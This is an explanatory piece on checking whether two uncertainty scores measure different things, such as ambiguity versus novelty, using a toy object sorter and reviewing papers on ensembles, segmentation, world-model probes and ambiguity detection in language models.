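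## Testing whether two scores measure different things

Suppose a sorter asks about a small red egg but checks its features when a 20 cm red cube arrives. It needs one score that responds to disagreement between rival rules and another that responds to size. Two scores with different names can still respond to the same thing. An engineer can check for this before deployment by making test objects that differ either in size or in whether the rules disagree about them, but not both.

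### Four groups of objects

For the sorter, with novelty judged by size, the test goes like this:

1. Make at least 100 objects of each type: 10 cm red cubes, 20 cm red cubes, 10 cm red eggs and 20 cm red eggs. If the belt carries grey spheres, include those too, because a "disagreement" score may really respond to random labels.
2. Compare groups that differ in one respect. Small and large red cubes differ only in novelty, and small red cubes and small red eggs differ only in ambiguity.
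3. Calculate the AUROC of each score on both comparisons, including the one where it should fail. A good disagreement score gets close to 1 on cubes against eggs and about 0.5 on small against large cubes.
4. Repeat the size comparison with eggs and the shape comparison with large objects. A score that has already reached its maximum because of one factor can't respond to the other.
5. Calculate the correlation between the two scores over equal numbers of all four types, and again within each type.

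With 100 objects in each group, a score unrelated to the difference between them will have an AUROC between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of tests. The test should exclude any objects used to tune the scores.

If the novelty score counts colour and shape jointly, a red egg differs from an ordinary cube in both novelty and ambiguity. It is fairer to compare the egg with an object that is just as unfamiliar but not ambiguous. A striped red cube would work if the novelty score counts stripes and nobody could plausibly have meant to sort by them.

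### What a single benchmark hides

Suppose an engineer tests two "disagreement" scores on one out-of-distribution benchmark, with 10 cm red cubes as the familiar objects and 20 cm red eggs as the unfamiliar ones. The AUROCs in this table are invented:

| Comparison (invented numbers) | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: small red cubes against large red eggs | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Size only: small against large red cubes | 0.95 | 0.50 |
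| Shape only: small red cubes against small red eggs | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The benchmark can't be used to distinguish the two scores, because its unfamiliar objects are both novel and ambiguous. The other two rows show that score A varies only with size, so a sorter that relied on it would put small red eggs in a bin without asking.

A correlation can mislead in the same way. Suppose one score perfectly detects large objects and another perfectly detects red eggs. The same two scores have a correlation of 1 on the benchmark, 0 on a set with equal numbers of all four types, and 0.38 on a set where 70% of the objects are small red cubes and each of the other types makes up 10%.

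### When correlated scores are a bad sign

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 19 ways of estimating uncertainty on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of them produce a range of predictions, whose uncertainty can be split into average entropy (the "aleatoric" figure) and mutual information (the "epistemic" one). The rank correlation between these two figures was at least 0.78 for all twelve on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10, so images that scored high on one figure usually scored high on the other.

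Some of this correlation comes from the images, since those that people find hard to label are also rarer in the training set. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh put this unavoidable part at 0.45 or less, based on the correlation between the models' epistemic scores and disagreement among human labellers. That ceiling is doubtful, because even the scores that best predicted human disagreement mostly had a correlation with it of only 0.37 to 0.46.

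Their more useful result is a correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis distance in a network's features and a score computed from an ordinary network's label probabilities. The distance detected slightly corrupted images better than any other method, and it was unrelated to human disagreement. However, the researchers had tuned it on corruptions of the same severity, which gave it an advantage in that test, and its lead disappeared at the next severity level.

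de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reply that a high correlation doesn't prove failure. If the two true uncertainties rise and fall together in a dataset, accurate estimates of them must do so too. They also point out that it isn't enough for each score to respond to its own factor. Total entropy responds to both factors, so it would pass as a measure of either one. Each score must also stay level when only the other factor changes.

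De Jong and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether the two scores measure different things. In one, they retrained models on between 1% and 100% of the data, which changes how much a model can learn but not how noisy the labels are. In the other, they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels. With ensembles, mutual information behaved roughly as it should, falling as the training set grew and changing little as the labels got noisier. Average entropy failed the test because it rose as the training set grew, although the labels were no noisier. Wimmer and colleagues had mostly found that it fell with more data. The training schedule may explain the difference, since de Jong and colleagues trained for more passes when they had less data, which can make a network overconfident. Mutual information also passed and average entropy also failed with an ensemble trained on ImageNet.

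These results are encouraging for mutual information, but neither experiment involved rival rules. An ensemble whose members had all learned colour could pass both experiments and still give a red egg a score of zero, which only the comparison between cubes and eggs would reveal.

Even in a balanced test set, the formula can create some correlation between average entropy and mutual information, because small ensembles can't produce certain combinations of the two. Christensen and colleagues mapped these impossible combinations. They also found that average entropy often detected held-out image classes better than mutual information did, although the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" suggest the opposite.

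### Ambiguity and shift in segmentation

In image segmentation, a model labels every pixel, for example as part of a tumour or not. In *ValUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested whether average entropy and mutual information could separate ambiguous borders from unfamiliar images. They created the ambiguity and the unfamiliarity separately, and tested both scores on each.

Their simplest data were artificial 3D scans of spheres and cubes. To create ambiguity, they blurred the edges of the spheres and simulated three people who drew the border differently. To create a shift, they changed the objects' colour, shape or position. The scores behaved as the theory predicts. Average entropy matched the places where the simulated people disagreed. Mutual information didn't match those places, but it did detect the shifted scans.

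The two scores separated less cleanly on real data. On CT scans of lung nodules outlined by four radiologists, mutual information often picked up the radiologists' disagreement as well, and average entropy had no clear advantage. For street scenes, the researchers trained models on video game images, randomly swapping the labels of some classes a third of the time, and used photographs of real streets as the shift. The scores separated better here, but how well average entropy captured the swapped labels varied a lot between models. Mutual information detected the shift on every dataset.

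Its advantage over the other scores grew when the familiar images contained more ambiguity. If the familiar images are all clear, almost any uncertainty score will rise on unfamiliar ones and look like a novelty detector. A test set therefore needs ambiguous familiar inputs, which is why the sorter's test set includes small red eggs and grey spheres.

Some researchers had claimed that comparing a model's predictions on altered copies of an image measures ambiguity in the data, and others had claimed that it measures the model's own uncertainty, but none had tested these claims. Kahl and colleagues also tested this method and found that it behaved much like an ensemble, so the second claim was closer to correct.

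They also found that when an image contained a single object, adding up the uncertainty of all its pixels to get one image score mostly measured the object's size. A 20 cm cube covers four times as many pixels as a 10 cm cube photographed from the same distance, so a summed disagreement score could flag the larger cube even if the models disagreed no more about each pixel.

### A matched test in a world model

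A *world model* is a network that learns to predict what will happen next in an environment, using an internal state that it updates at every step. *Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, August 2026) tested whether this state records that the model has recently been making bad predictions. The main experiment used a small world model trained on a simulated cart with a swinging pole. It compared a score from a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the internal state, with a score based on disagreement among five world models.

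The matched test held surprise nearly constant while reconstruction error varied. Surprise here means how far the model's prediction was from the observation that followed. Aadithiyan pooled 10,000 ordinary states with noisy copies of them and sorted the pool into ten bins by surprise. Within each bin, the test compared the 30% of states the model reconstructed best with the 30% it reconstructed worst. The two groups had almost equal surprise (22.9 and 23.9 nats), but their reconstruction errors differed by a factor of nine.

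| AUROC | Probe | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting surprise in ordinary states | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Matched test | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Detecting novel states | 0.49 | 0.97 |

The two scores look interchangeable on ordinary states, but the other rows show that they measure different things. Increasing the ensemble from two models to five raised its AUROC on novel states from 0.87 to 0.97 but left its AUROC on the matched test at about 0.55. The added noise doesn't explain the probe's result, since the probe scored 0.71 when Aadithiyan rebuilt the matched test without the noisy copies. The paper's text describes the ensemble's matched result as below chance in some places and near chance in others, but 0.55 is slightly above chance.

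The paper's probe detects "confusion", which here means a run of recent prediction errors and doesn't involve rival hypotheses. A running count of surprising steps, weighted towards recent ones, explains 80% of the variation in the probe's output. If a red egg arrived after 1,000 ordinary objects, such a probe would have no recent errors to detect, even though the colour and shape rules would disagree about the egg.

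The result also held clearly on only one of three tasks. Averaged over several training runs, the probe's matched AUROC was 0.72 for the cart and pole, 0.65 for a reaching arm and 0.40 for a pendulum. Aadithiyan traced the failure to how the test formed its groups. For the cart and pole, states with a higher reconstruction error also tended to follow more surprises. Among equally surprising pendulum states, the relationship was slightly negative, so the group meant to be more "confused" was less confused. Before trusting a matched test, an engineer should check that the groups differ in the factor the test is supposed to vary.

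### Varied answers from language models

A common way to measure a language model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. *Semantic entropy* groups answers with the same meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. But answers can vary because the model lacks the relevant information, because several answers are right, or because the question has several meanings.

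In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores still detect missing knowledge when a question has several right answers. For about 3,000 questions, they counted related facts in Wikipedia to estimate how often each right answer should appear. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", this gave 36% for fuel, 35% for heat and 29% for oxygen. They defined the model's error as the divergence between these shares and the model's probabilities, then measured how often a score ranked two questions correctly by that error, where guessing would get 0.5.

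| Questions | Semantic entropy | Mutual information across three models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, one right answer | 0.73–0.91 | 0.85–0.87 |
| MAQA\*, several right answers | 0.52–0.59 | 0.50–0.51 |
| AmbigQA\*, often several right answers | 0.57–0.67 | 0.58–0.60 |

They also prove that no score computed from one model's answer probabilities can fix this. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 50% each. If both are right and equally common, its error is zero. If only one is right, its error is 0.693 nats. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so any score computed from them is also the same.

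The proof is sound, but the choice of target makes the measured results look worse than they might be in practice. A model that always answers "heat" gives a right answer, yet it counts as badly wrong because it assigns no probability to fuel or oxygen. The paper's argument against mutual information also depends on this target. Its example is an ensemble whose members are each certain of a different answer, when all those answers are equally right. The average prediction then matches the target exactly, although mutual information is at its maximum. This shows that mutual information fails as a measure of the average prediction's error, but it still correctly reflects the disagreement among the members.

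*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separates the causes with a matched design closer to the sorter's. It uses 539 sets of three questions on the same subject, one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer without clarification. It measures how well 16 uncertainty scores rank five models' answers by quality, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on questions with one right answer, 0.43 on questions with several, and 0.44 when vague questions were added to the single-answer ones. The models' stated confidence scored 0.61, 0.26 and 0.42 in the same three cases.

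Questions with several right answers made the models look too uncertain. Vague questions had the opposite effect, because a model often settles on one meaning and answers consistently.

### Detecting ambiguous questions

Researchers have tried to measure ambiguity more directly by changing the question. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) describes a method that generates several clarifications of a question and treats disagreement between the resulting answers as a sign of ambiguity. Two papers from 2026 examine possible weaknesses in methods that rely on varied answers or rewritten questions.

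Lee, Park and colleagues point out in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (August 2026) that different answers to a question can all be true. "Where is the Colosseum?" might get the answers Rome, Italy and Europe. "What is the capital of Georgia?" might get Tbilisi and Atlanta, which can't both be right for the same Georgia. The paper calls a question ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under any single interpretation. Its system generates up to ten candidate answers, uses another model to judge whether each pair conflicts, and trains a classifier on the pattern of conflicts.

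They report F1 scores, which combine the share of cases a detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct. On factual questions, with a 14-billion-parameter model, their system scored 61 for ambiguous questions and 86 for unambiguous ones. A detector based on the entropy of the answers scored 50 and 2, so it called nearly every question ambiguous. A better threshold might have helped it, and their system had the advantage of training on the same benchmark. On a different benchmark, their system still scored 79 and 69, against 67 and 7 for the entropy-based detector.

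Checking whether answers conflict solves the Colosseum problem but doesn't fully separate ambiguity from ignorance. A model that hasn't reliably learned whether Australia's capital is Sydney or Canberra also produces two conflicting answers. Lee, Park and colleagues train their classifier to ignore a single invented answer that conflicts with all the others, but a model that gives a right answer and a wrong one equally often would produce the same pattern as the Georgia question.

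In *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (October 2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues argue that a language model asked to rephrase a question may narrow it to one meaning. For example, it might rephrase "When did the team win the championship?" to name a particular team. They therefore change the question slightly using fixed rules that don't require understanding it, such as swapping in a synonym or expanding "who's" to "who is", and measure how much the answers vary.

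The method's AUROC, averaged over four datasets, was between 0.62 and 0.64 for the three model families tested, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for semantic entropy. In one test on questions about pictures, a version that used the model's internal signals to choose which words to change had an AUROC of 0.708. When a language model paraphrased the questions instead, the AUROC fell to 0.637.

These are still weak detectors. In the best setting, with an AUROC of 0.79, the method missed 164 of 540 ambiguous questions. In 154 of those, it was unclear which object the question referred to, and the model often picked the same one every time. Of the 46 clear questions the method wrongly flagged, 22 asked the model to count something, and those answers probably varied because the model was bad at counting.

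An ambiguity score can still be useful alongside an uncertainty score. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding information about ambiguity improved error prediction for every model, dataset and uncertainty score tested. The method needs training questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear.

### Ambiguous requests and ambiguous concepts

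All these language-model tests concern ambiguous requests. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) defines a request as ambiguous when several solutions satisfy all its requirements. This kind of ambiguity depends on the request, not on the model, so a model can be very uncertain about a clear request. An ambiguous training concept is a gap in what a model could learn from its training data, and it can affect clear requests too.

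Suppose the sorter could take written instructions. If two red cubes are on the belt and a user writes "remove the red cube", the request is ambiguous, even if the sorter has learned exactly what a red cube is. The user can clarify by adding "the one on the left", but that applies only to this request. If the user points to a red egg and writes "put this in the rube bin if it's a rube", the request is clear, but the training data don't determine whether the egg is a rube. The user may not know, because the answer depends on what the trainer meant by "rube". The trainer's answer would apply to every later red egg.

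If the sorter had learned only colour, it would call the red egg a rube however the request was worded, so rewording wouldn't reveal that the training data leave the egg's label open. A detector that catches vague questions may therefore miss ambiguous concepts entirely. To test for both, an engineer could write a clear and a vague version of each request and pair each version with a red cube, whose label the training data settle, and with a red egg, whose label they don't.
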